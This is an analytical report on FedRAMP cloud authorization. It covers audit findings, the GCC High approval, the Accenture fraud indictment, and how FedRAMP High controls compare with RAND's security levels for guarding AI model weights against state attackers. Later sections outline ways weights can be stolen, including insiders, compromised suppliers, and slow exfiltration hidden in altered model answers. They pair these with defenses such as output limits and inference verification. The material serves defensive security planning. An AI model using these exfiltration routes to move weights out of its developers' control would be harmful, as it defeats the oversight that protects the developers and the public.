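The GSA inspector general's audit plan for 2017 included a review of how FedRAMP accredits assessors. After preliminary work, the inspector general decided that risks in the program office deserved attention instead and changed the subject of the audit.

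### Goals for speed and volume

Much of the revised audit criticizes a mission statement for being too long, but it also lists the FedRAMP office's goals and objectives. The office wanted to increase the number of authorized services and to ensure that no authorization took longer than six months. It also had a goal to "maintain internal quality controls" but had set no objective for it.

An office that counts and times authorizations but has no target for their quality will quickly notice a growing queue but may not notice shallower reviews. An official at the FedRAMP office told the auditors that it faced outside pressure to speed up the process while keeping its standards. The lack of a published quality target doesn't prove that the office neglected quality, because reviewers can work carefully without one. The auditors worked between October 2016 and May 2018, so the goals they criticized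 are old.

GSA agreed to all three recommendations, which were to shorten the mission statement, make the objectives specific and measurable, and align the mission, goals and objectives. The GSA Office of Inspector General did not examine any provider's security or any assessor's report in this audit, so the audit does not prove that authorized services are insecure.

### What the agencies objected to

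Several agencies argued that the auditors had treated missing paperwork as a lack of security. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention complained in 2019 that GAO had focused narrowly on authorization documents and ignored the rest of the agency's security process. GAO replied that it had also reviewed the agency's procedures.

The EPA disputed the finding about its test report because an accredited assessor had supplied full documentation of the results. GAO kept the finding because an important control had failed an earlier test, and the EPA's documents did not summarize how the agency had checked that the repair worked. This is one of the more worrying details in the 2019 review, since a failed control may well still be broken if its repair hasn't been shown to work.

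The auditors withdrew two recommendations after agencies provided more evidence. The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) sent additional material about its security plan in 2019, and Transportation produced proof in 2026 that it used vulnerability tools on one of its systems. Other agencies may have done work they never documented, so the published counts could overstate the problem.

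The findings probably don't overstate the problem by much. GAO's 2026 review took 14 months, and agencies could comment on a draft. If an agency can't find any record of a monthly review after more than a year of questions, either nobody did the review or nobody could learn anything from it later. In its comments on the draft, the State Department described new formal procedures for monitoring its platform. GAO kept its recommendation because State still hadn't shown that anyone had done the reviews.

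### What became of the recommendations

| Review | Recommendations | Replies | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA Office of Inspector General, March 2019 | 3 | GSA agreed | Agreed in March 2019 |
| GAO, December 2019 | 25 | GSA and the health department agreed, USAID mostly agreed, the EPA mostly disagreed, OMB took no position | OMB had not carried out its one recommendation by January 2024 |
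| DoD Office of Inspector General, February 2023 | 6 | Mostly agreed; the Air Force and DISA agreed in part | Five "resolved", one unresolved, none closed in February 2023 |
| GAO, May 2023 | 35 | Homeland Security agreed, the other three took no position | 9 not fully carried out in April 2026 |
| GAO, January 2024 | 3 | GSA agreed, OMB did not comment | Open when issued |
| GAO, September 2024 | 17 | Not given in the 2026 review | 12 not fully carried out in April 2026 |
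| GAO, June 2026 | 12 | VA agreed, State took no position, the SBA did not reply | VA planned its changes by November 2026 |

In the Defense Department's audit, a "resolved" recommendation is one on which managers have only agreed to take suitable action. The inspector general closes it after seeing proof that they did. The unresolved recommendation concerned the Air Force, which promised to update its guidance but did not say whether its officials would reconsider the two approvals.

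GAO's open 2019 recommendation to OMB was to monitor whether agencies used FedRAMP and hold them to account. OMB had told GAO that it had no way to enforce its own guidance. The 2024 recommendations were partly about finishing new FedRAMP guidance, which OMB issued six months later as Young's memorandum.

About three-quarters of the 2023 recommendations no longer appeared as open three years later, so those departments have probably improved. But their progress is weak evidence about agencies that haven't been audited, because a reviewed agency has a list of specific defects to fix and auditors who will ask about them. For its 2026 review, GAO examined four new agencies and found weaknesses in monitoring, incident response and contracts at several of them, much like those of 2023.

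In March 2026 the inspectors general's council published best practices based on 35 reports that GAO and 19 inspectors general's offices wrote from 2014 to 2024. According to GAO, the recommended practices include effective continuous monitoring and oversight of providers. Because so many offices found related problems, a few badly run agencies are unlikely to explain the pattern. But the 35 reports may include some of the GAO reviews already described, so they aren't entirely separate evidence, and the number of reports can't be turned into a failure rate.

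### How much these findings count against an authorization

A popular argument for authorized services is that many agencies have approved them, so somebody would have noticed a serious problem. In principle, this argument could be strong if agencies decide independently whether to read a service's reports. In 2026, 75% of systems had a documented review. If ten agencies use a service and each independently has a 75% chance of reading its reports, the chance that none of them does is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

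The Defense Department's audit undermines the assumption that agency approvals are independent checks. None of the five officials read further, because they all trusted the same two authorization processes. If ten agencies skip the reading for the same reason, their ten approvals involve no more scrutiny than one. The number of agency approvals on a Marketplace listing therefore shows how popular a service is, but it is only weak evidence of how many people have checked it.

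Even if one agency reviewed a package carefully, other agencies might not benefit much. Agencies told GAO in 2018 that nondisclosure agreements with providers made it hard to share what they learned from a review. Access to a package initially lasted 30 days, which one official considered too short, although agencies could renew it by email. Many documents were copy-protected, so staff could not load them into their own monitoring tools. FedRAMP's move to data that software can read should remove some of these obstacles.

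The auditors' findings are a reason to lower the estimate of how many assessor mistakes later readers catch, but they give almost no reason to change the estimate of how often assessors make them. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor wrongly passes 5% of a Moderate service's 323 controls, or about 16. If agency reviewers catch half of these mistakes, eight remain, and if nobody reads the documents, all 16 remain. Half is a generous figure for reviewers who read reports without testing anything, since they can notice a contradiction or an old date but not a false test result.

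To estimate the assessor's error rate, auditors would have to retest controls on an authorized service, perhaps 60 drawn at random from those the assessor had passed. If 5% of the passed controls should have failed, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A clean result would therefore be decent evidence that this assessor's error rate on that service was below 5%, though auditors would learn little from it about other assessors.

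The timing of such an audit would also matter. If auditors find a control broken a year after the assessment, the assessor may have made a mistake, or an engineer may have changed a setting since. Auditors could tell these apart by repeating the tests within days of the assessment or by checking a dated history of the settings. The automated records of 20x services should make that history easier to check.

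GAO's 2019, 2024 and 2026 reviews and the Defense Department's audit relied on documents, interviews and questionnaires, so they can't provide this estimate. Some of the 35 reports behind the council's synthesis may contain direct tests. An audit that retested a provider's controls would be more useful for judging that provider than all the document reviews combined, especially if it covered the systems that hold the model weights.

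## When the assessor could not see inside: Microsoft GCC High and the Accenture indictment

The auditors mostly looked at what agencies do with a finished authorization package. Outsiders can rarely see how a doubtful package gets approved. In March 2026 ProPublica described one such approval, that of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of Microsoft's Office 365 services for sensitive government data. The article drew on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Three months earlier, the Justice Department had announced criminal charges over a different cloud platform, whose manager allegedly hid its defects from assessors.

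### From the first ATO to the authorization

The Justice Department allowed only U.S. citizens to maintain its computer systems unless it granted a waiver, and its specialists believed GCC High could meet such strict requirements. Microsoft hired an assessor to evaluate the product, and the department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. The Marketplace began to list the product as "in process", which gave Microsoft free advertising.

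FedRAMP's reviewers received the package that April and quickly noticed that it lacked adequate data-flow diagrams. FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data as it travels between servers, so that someone who intercepts it can't read it. Reviewers need to know exactly where the service encrypts and decrypts the data, because anyone with access to it while it is decrypted can read it.

Microsoft said drawing such diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that, according to a former reviewer, didn't show where encryption and decryption happened. FedRAMP supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had enough detail, and the reviewer said the review never got past Exchange.

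John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP, arguing that without a standard for the diagrams, reviewers could always find something missing. Microsoft also says it found other ways to share the information. The reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. That counts against Bergin's explanation, although the reviewers are a party to the dispute. Amazon and Google also had an easier task, because they built their clouds from scratch while Microsoft adapted decades-old software. Two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its systems. If so, Microsoft may not have been hiding anything, but a company that can't trace its data will also find it hard to be sure it has encrypted the data everywhere.

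FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review in October 2023, a few months after Chinese state hackers stole government email from a cheaper version of the product. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review over three and a half years, or about 11 hours a month. That seems little for a suite of many services, though the reviewers spent much of that period waiting for answers. Conrad told Microsoft it would have to start over if it still wanted an authorization.

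Microsoft and the Justice Department objected at a meeting that December. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the work the assessor and the department had already done, and Rogers supported him. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the job and her decisions. She says through the company that FedRAMP improperly dismissed the department's evaluation.

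In the summer of 2024, FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team. The team put the diagrams aside and tried to examine evidence from Microsoft directly. It got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in areas including vulnerability scanning and the speed of repairs. In its summary, the team noted a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. In an attached cover report, it described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the package carefully. Microsoft says that it never received the team's findings from FedRAMP and that it has met the conditions of the authorization.

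The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High left data unencrypted, and none of this proves that it did. But according to the minutes of one meeting, a reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside a closed part of the system. That is a reason to expect more problems in the parts nobody examined, though perhaps fewer than in the parts the reviewers chose to look at first.

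### Why refusal became expensive

FedRAMP's reviewers wrote that refusing authorization would affect the agencies already using GCC High. They judged it a "better value" to authorize the product with conditions. By then, defense contractors such as Boeing were also using GCC High, because Microsoft marketed it as meeting the FedRAMP standards that the Pentagon required of them. Some contractors feared they were out of compliance and could lose their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

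Some invented figures show how much deployment changes the decision. Suppose a serious breach would cost an agency $500 million. Before the agency has installed anything, choosing a rival product costs an extra $1 million, so the rival is worth choosing if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 0.2 percentage points. Once the agency has moved its email and files, switching costs $20 million, so the rival has to lower the chance by more than 4 points. Doubts that would have justified a refusal in 2020 may therefore not have justified one in 2024.

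Having more agencies doesn't change these thresholds, because the possible harm grows along with the switching costs, but it does mean that more officials would fight a refusal. FedRAMP's reviewers had no estimate to compare with either threshold. One told the Justice Department that they couldn't "even quantify the unknowns".

FedRAMP's decision is defensible. A refusal would not necessarily have stopped agencies from using GCC High, since they could sign their own ATOs and OMB had never enforced its rule against unauthorized services. Authorizing the product with conditions at least let FedRAMP keep some influence over how Microsoft ran it, and may have been the best option left in December 2024. The more serious mistake was letting agencies deploy the product for years while the reviewers' main question remained unanswered.

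When FedRAMP authorizes a service because refusal would be too disruptive, the authorization is weak evidence that the service is secure, even if granting it was good policy. Nobody could tell from GCC High's authorization alone that the reviewers had worked through only two of its services. The warning was in the cover report, but the military officials in the Defense Department's audit had not read even the routine documents on the services they used. For any widely used service, a careful reader should compare the date of the first agency ATO with the date of the FedRAMP authorization, and ask for whatever FedRAMP wrote when it approved the package.

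AI services could put FedRAMP in the same position. If agencies come to depend on a chatbot that has only a pilot certification, FedRAMP will find it harder to reject it under the full rules.

### What the assessors reported in private

Two assessment firms worked on GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that Microsoft had made it "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a sufficient assessment. Kratos still recommended the product in its official assessment.

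FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share, in confidence, criticism that they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in their official reports. People who had worked with and for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the government might otherwise never have learned of some problems. They also acknowledged that the practice undermined the purpose of an independent assessment.

Those involved dispute much of this account:

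- Kratos stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It says that Microsoft supplied all the diagrams FedRAMP's requirements called for, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation.
- Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them.
- Microsoft says that it knows of no private reports, and that none would have been necessary because it cooperated with its assessors.
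- GSA did not answer questions about the private reports. It says that an assessor who has such a problem should state it as a formal finding, so that the provider can fix it.

The claim about what Coalfire and Kratos said comes from one anonymous person, so it deserves some caution, but other evidence makes it more believable. Conrad's October 2023 email shows that FedRAMP itself still lacked the information three years later. FedRAMP also put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. Kratos and FedRAMP may have meant different things by a sufficient assessment, since Kratos refers to FedRAMP's written requirements and the reviewers wanted to understand the encryption.

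*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), a follow-up by one of ProPublica's reporters, describes the assessors' pay, which comes from the providers they assess, as a conflict of interest. A firm that writes a harsh report may put off other clients and lose this one, since the provider can hire a different firm next year. The agencies that would benefit from the report pay the firm nothing. GSA answers that the arrangement creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards. Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, and many of those auditors do honest work.

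GSA's answer is less convincing because FedRAMP asked assessors for private criticism. If the program had believed that fees never influenced what assessors wrote, it would have had little reason to offer them another way to report problems. Agencies could read only the official report, so they also knew less than FedRAMP did. The absence of complaints in an assessor's report is therefore weak evidence that the assessor had none.

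The corrective action plan shows that FedRAMP can discipline an assessor, but in this case its own staff had spent years studying the same product. When FedRAMP checks only that a package is complete, it is much less likely to notice that an assessor gave up too easily.

In March 2026, GSA did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High and instead defended the program in general terms. The June rules require assessors to carry out technical checks, which address part of the problem, whether or not this case prompted them. An assessor who follows those rules shouldn't pass an encryption control based only on a strategy paper. Ending assessors' recommendations on the program path is less clearly an improvement. It removes the pressure to recommend a paying client, but an assessor with concerns also never has to refuse to recommend one.

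### The engineers missing from the security plan

Microsoft used engineers based in China to help service GCC High, despite the Justice Department's citizenship rule. A company spokesperson acknowledged that the written security plan Microsoft gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said Microsoft had told Justice officials about them before 2020. A Justice employee told ProPublica that officials learned of the arrangement in 2025 from ProPublica's reporting.

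Both accounts could be true. Microsoft may have told a few officials who later left or forgot, and their successors would have had only the plan to rely on. A provider's spoken disclosure is therefore much less useful than a written one, even if the provider is honest.

Microsoft had defended its use of China-based engineers, saying it was "tightly monitored" and had further layers of protection. After ProPublica's first story in July 2025, Microsoft announced that it would stop the practice for Defense Department work, and it has since done so for government systems in general. The Defense Department was still investigating in March 2026. ProPublica does not claim in its report on GCC High that any of these engineers stole data.

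The omission still matters because vulnerability scans and penetration tests would probably have missed what the plan left out. Neither would flag an engineer who logs in with a valid account to repair a server. An assessor could find the problem by asking who holds the maintenance accounts and where they work, but would have little reason to ask if the plan gave the impression that all the staff were in the United States.

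The same gap would concern anyone who guards model weights, since a maintenance engineer may be able to reach the machines that hold them. A state that can pressure such an engineer, or the engineer's family, may not need to break in. A provider should be able to list every group with maintenance access, including contractors, and give each group's employer and country. The reader can then ask the assessor to compare that list with several months of login records.

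### What prosecutors allege in the Accenture case

A federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, on 9 December 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), she faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. She has pleaded not guilty.

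The court papers call her employer "Company A". Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services. The company faces no charges and says it reported the matter to the government itself.

Company A, Hillmer's employer, sold a cloud platform to federal agencies from about 2017 to 2022. Its customers included the Army, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the State Department, according to the law firm WSGR's client alert *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 Hillmer misled assessors and officials to obtain and keep a FedRAMP High authorization, and to win Army work that the law firm blog Alston Privacy values at more than $29 million.

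The most detailed public account of the allegations is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 17 June 2026. This table lists some of them:

| Date | Document | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Request to approve a significant change | It misrepresented more than 100 controls |
| July 2020 | Readiness report for the High level | It misstated which controls were in place |
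| December 2020 and May 2021 | Security plans and assessment reports | The plans described missing controls, such as multi-factor login, as "fully implemented" |
| August and September 2021 | Presentations to assessors and Army officials | They used old diagrams that overstated the platform's technology |

The government alleges that the platform was missing controls in five areas: login with hardware tokens, management of accounts and privileges, central collection of logs, live monitoring, and incident response. These controls should stop or at least reveal an intruder with a stolen password. If the allegations are true, the platform held FedRAMP's highest level of authorization while it lacked much of this protection.

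Prosecutors also allege that Hillmer told others to hide the true state of the system during tests and demonstrations. A provider can stage a demonstration fairly easily. An assessor who watches an employee log in with a hardware token learns only that one token works on one account. The provider would find it much harder to fool an assessor who picked 20 accounts from the login system's own records and checked whether each could get in without a token. A reader with access to the assessor's workbook can look for a record of who chose the accounts and who operated the computer.

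According to the indictment, a colleague repeatedly warned Hillmer that the platform did not meet the requirements. An outside firm also allegedly warned her that the platform failed to meet more than 100 controls and readiness requirements. The government identifies this firm as Kratos. The judge calls it only "an outside firm", which leaves open whether it was advising Company A or assessing it. If the government is right, Kratos found the gaps in this platform and reported them to the company, whereas FedRAMP considered its work on GCC High too soft. The two cases are a reason not to judge an assessment by the firm's name alone.

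Hillmer's lawyers argued that the charges were too vague for her to prepare a defense. They asked for a list of the false statements, pointing out that the five areas contain about 67 controls. Judge Loren AliKhan denied the request on 17 June 2026, finding that the indictment, a disclosure letter from the government and the evidence it had handed over gave Hillmer enough information. That evidence runs to more than 17 million pages. The judge did not decide whether any of the allegations were true, and the case had not yet gone to trial.

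The wire fraud charges carry a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. How much this deters people from lying to an assessor depends on their chance of being caught, which nobody has measured.

### Why two cases give no failure rate

These two cases don't show how often authorizations go wrong. Reporters and prosecutors chose them because something seemed to have gone wrong, so dividing them by the roughly 660 certified services, which gives about 0.3%, would not produce a meaningful failure rate. One of the cases is also still an accusation.

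Suppose 6 of 660 services had failures this serious, and each had a one-in-three chance of becoming public. We would expect to hear of two. We would also expect to hear of two if 66 services had such failures and each had a 1-in-33 chance of becoming public. The failure rate would be about 1% in the first scenario and 10% in the second, and we can't tell from the two known cases which is closer to the truth.

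A case often becomes public because one insider decides to disclose it. ProPublica relied on people who were willing to talk and on records from inside FedRAMP, while Accenture says that it reported itself. Whistleblowers also started 11 of the 17 settled cases in the Justice Department's wider campaign against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). Most of those cases concerned a Pentagon contract clause rather than FedRAMP, so they can't provide a failure rate either. Such counts may also miss providers whose employees stay quiet.

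The GCC High case shows that FedRAMP can authorize a service before its reviewers understand how the service protects data. The internal summary and Conrad's email are enough to establish this without the anonymous interviews. The case is a poor guide to how a small company would fare, because a startup that failed to produce its diagrams for three years would have had no large department to argue for it, and a rejection would have inconvenienced few customers.

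The Accenture case is weaker evidence for now because it has not been decided. A conviction would show that a manager can get a platform through two years of assessments by hiding its defects, though an acquittal would not rule this out. Checking for staged demonstrations takes an assessor little effort either way.

In the latest settlement that Arnold & Porter describe, consultants had also told the contractor, ILC Dover, that dozens of controls were missing. ILC Dover settled without admitting liability. Companies often hire outside specialists to look for gaps before an official assessment, and a specialist whose client wants to find them has less reason to understate them. A customer can ask the provider for the specialist's report and for proof that the gaps were fixed.

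## How the tested protections compare with a state attacker's methods

FedRAMP's baselines don't specify which attackers a service should withstand, so the comparison needs an outside account of what attackers can do. The most detailed one for model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND. It draws on published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to gain access to the weights, most of which have already worked against real targets.

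### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts hacking operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and describes five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop most operations of the matching class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these definitions.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Some of the measures RAND adds |
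|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Managed encryption keys, monitoring of weight copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, an insider threat program |
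| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A fully isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

Insiders are in the third class despite having little money, because they start with access that outsiders would have to win.

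State attackers appear in the fourth and fifth of these classes. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A company could therefore be safe from a state's routine spying and still lose its model weights if stealing them became a national priority.

Even at SL4, a system is expected to stop only "most" standard operations. Suppose it has a 90% chance of stopping each one, and states mount five independent operations against it over several years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

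Compliance with FedRAMP High is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4, on top of everything in SL1 to SL3. The certification alone therefore doesn't put a service at SL4, even though a provider could truthfully tell a customer that it is "an SL4 measure".

The levels are rough. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore more reliable for finding what a service lacks than for predicting that a particular attack will fail.

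### Work on the top level since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also judged that standard commercial products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That judgment applies to FedRAMP because customers reach certified services over a network.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five classes to the techniques developers use to build better models. They list 44 attack paths and report that experts worried most about human ones, such as bribery and careless conversation. A thief who learns these techniques can train his own model instead of stealing the weights, if he has the data and computing power.

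*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most concrete proposal for the top level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies, data center operators and former government officials. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

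The draft is an overlay, a set of stricter instructions for existing NIST controls. Its full version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's cloud requirements for Secret information, which incorporate FedRAMP High. Like RAND, the task force starts with the FedRAMP baseline and relies on additional measures for most of the protection against states.

Several parts of this design may not work. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against the strongest states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a separate research agenda, proposes new hardware to protect weights and calls defense against top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

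NIST is developing its own overlays for AI systems, which are planned to cover model weights. Until it finishes them, FedRAMP assessors have no official weight-specific requirements to test.

### The High baseline against seven attack paths

The table compares the Rev5 High baseline with seven groups of attack paths that matter for weights. An "unknown flaw", also called a zero-day, is one that the software's maker hasn't discovered. The last column assumes the provider has implemented the listed controls properly.

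| Attack path | Relevant controls | What an assessor would test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | IA-2 (login), AC-2 (accounts) | Whether sampled accounts refuse a login without the second factor | Stolen session tokens, program logins, accounts outside the boundary |
| Unknown software flaws | CM-7(5) (approved programs only), SC-7 (network boundaries), SI-4 (monitoring) | Whether unapproved programs run, and whether alerts reach staff | The flaw itself, and any approved program that contains it |
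| Bribed or coerced staff | PS-3 (screening), AC-5 (separation of duties), AC-6 (least privilege) | Screening records and the access rights of sampled employees | A screened employee who misuses access that the job requires |
| Compromised suppliers | SR-6 (supplier reviews), SR-11 (genuine components), SI-7 (software integrity) | Review records, and whether the system rejects altered software | A harmful update that the real supplier has signed |
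| Physical access | PE-3 (entry), PE-6 (monitoring) | Locks, visitor logs and cameras, or another provider's authorization | Staff or technicians with a valid reason to enter |
| Attacks on hardware | SR-9 (tamper protection), SR-10 (inspection) | The tamper protection program and inspection records | Probing a running chip, or reading its electromagnetic emissions |
| Slow copying over permitted connections | SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration), SI-4 | Network rules, and the results of the provider's exfiltration tests | Small transfers that look like normal traffic |

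The baseline is strongest against stolen passwords. According to Schellman, Rev5 requires phishing-resistant login, and the High baseline requires the top level of identity assurance. A typical phishing-resistant method uses a hardware key that won't work on a fake website, so an employee who falls for a phishing email still can't give the attacker a usable login. State attackers steal passwords too, because it takes little effort, and this control makes them use a harder method.

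RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that well-implemented basic protections are valuable because they let a security team see and control its own systems. The High baseline requires many of these protections, including central logs, encrypted storage, guarded buildings and networks that block traffic by default. A service that has them all should stop most opportunistic attackers and many criminals. It would have most of the conventional measures RAND lists for SL2 and some of those for SL3, though RAND has not made this comparison itself.

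Raising an attacker's costs does less against a state than against a criminal. A criminal who needs an unknown flaw may have to buy one for hundreds of thousands of dollars. An intelligence service may already have several, and reusing one adds little expense, though it risks exposure. RAND identifies eight attack paths that are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defense against those paths.

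The FedRAMP High baseline is weakest against attackers who have legitimate access. Screening can show a criminal record or large debts, but it reveals little about pressure on an employee that starts after hiring. Maintenance staff abroad, such as the China-based engineers who serviced GCC High, are exposed to the same pressure. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action would help. This is control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue, and the SL5 draft applies it to operations on the weights. The FedRAMP High baseline doesn't require it, though a provider may adopt it.

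Two providers can also meet the same control with protections of very different strength. Control SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of data and to test that protection as often as it chooses. One provider might install software that looks for suspicious transfers. Under the SL5 draft, meeting the same control means physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, even if an intruder fully controls their software. An assessor could mark the control as satisfied in both cases, so a reader needs to know how the provider met it.

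The encryption requirements differ in a similar way. FedRAMP requires cryptographic modules that have passed a federal validation program. For links between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues call for a higher validation level and two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one manufacturer's device would not expose the traffic.

Penetration tests could reveal some of what the table doesn't show, but they are too short and restricted to simulate a year-long state operation.

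### Requirements written with advanced attackers in mind

The gaps exist because agencies choose a baseline by the harm a compromise could cause, not by the likely attacker. Two systems holding equally sensitive health records get the same baseline even if only one interests a foreign intelligence service.

NIST's SP 800-172, first published in 2021, adds 35 requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information connected to a critical program. The requirements are meant to counter the "advanced persistent threat", NIST's term for a skilled, well-funded attacker who keeps trying and adapts to the defenses. NIST assumes that such an attacker will sometimes get in, so many of the requirements limit what the attacker can do next. For example, a contractor must require two people for critical operations, isolate important systems and search its networks for undetected intruders.

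FedRAMP doesn't require SP 800-172, though some of the SP 800-172 requirements overlap with controls in FedRAMP's High baseline. An agency may separately ask contractors to meet it. Level 3, the highest level of the Pentagon's contractor certification, CMMC, uses 24 of the 35 requirements. RAND lists CMMC Level 3 among the measures for SL3, where the expected attackers are criminals and insiders. A company that met all of SP 800-172 would therefore have covered only a small part of what RAND asks for against state attackers.

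FedRAMP has tried to account for attackers' methods when choosing controls. While preparing Rev5, it worked with CISA to score controls by how well each could block, detect or help respond to the techniques in ATT&CK. It used the scores to decide which controls to add to NIST's baselines. The resulting High baseline has 410 controls, compared with 370 in NIST's and 421 in FedRAMP's previous revision.

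The exercise gave FedRAMP a reason to keep controls that counter real techniques and drop some that added paperwork, which is a sensible use of a provider's effort. But a score describes what a control can do when implemented well, and a particular provider may have implemented it badly. The score also depends on techniques that someone has observed and published. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. A baseline chosen to counter published techniques should therefore work better against criminals, whose attacks victims often discover, than against the stealthiest intelligence services.

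### Protections made for weights

Model weights are unusual secrets because they are both very large, often terabytes, and rarely read directly by people. Nearly everyone who uses a model needs only its answers. A defender can exploit these properties in ways that wouldn't work for email or case files.

RAND recommends that developers track copies of the weights at SL2 and centralize them at SL3, where authorized users work through software that only lets them run or adjust the model, without copying the files. The FedRAMP High baseline requires least privilege and an inventory inside the authorization boundary, but it doesn't limit the number of copies inside or outside that boundary.

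How many people should have access is harder to settle. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. In *[An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security]*, Google DeepMind explains the practical problem.

Many teams help train a model, so many people end up with access to its weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dedicated team that monitors how they use that access and looks for access to remove.

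**Limits on outgoing data.** RAND adds hardware limits on output at SL4. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A device that limited output to 1 megabyte per second would lengthen the theft to 23 days, and a limit of 10 kilobytes per second would lengthen it to more than six years.

Whether a developer can use such a limit depends on how much text its models produce. A research group whose models produce 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each, needs only 8 kilobytes per second. A public service that produces a million tokens per second needs 4 megabytes per second. A thief who could use that entire allowance to hide stolen data would have the weights in under six days. This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some considered very useful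 and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal use.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to protect busy services too. An intruder could hide pieces of the weights in altered answers, so the method checks whether a model's answers are ones it would really have given. This is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The High baseline permits both methods but requires neither.

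**Encryption during use.** The baseline requires encryption of data in storage and in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by keeping data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production.

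Confidential computing has since reached commercial AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out, however, that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. A provider that advertises confidential computing has gone beyond the FedRAMP baseline, but a state with access to the building may still be able to defeat that protection.

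At SL5, RAND wants weights kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers. The SL5 draft likewise covers training and internal use, and its main example is a company whose models are close to automating AI research. A certified cloud service can't be isolated like this because agencies have to reach it. RAND says that serving customers at SL5 will take further research. For now, a developer can give this protection only to models it keeps for itself.

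### What the developers say they can stop

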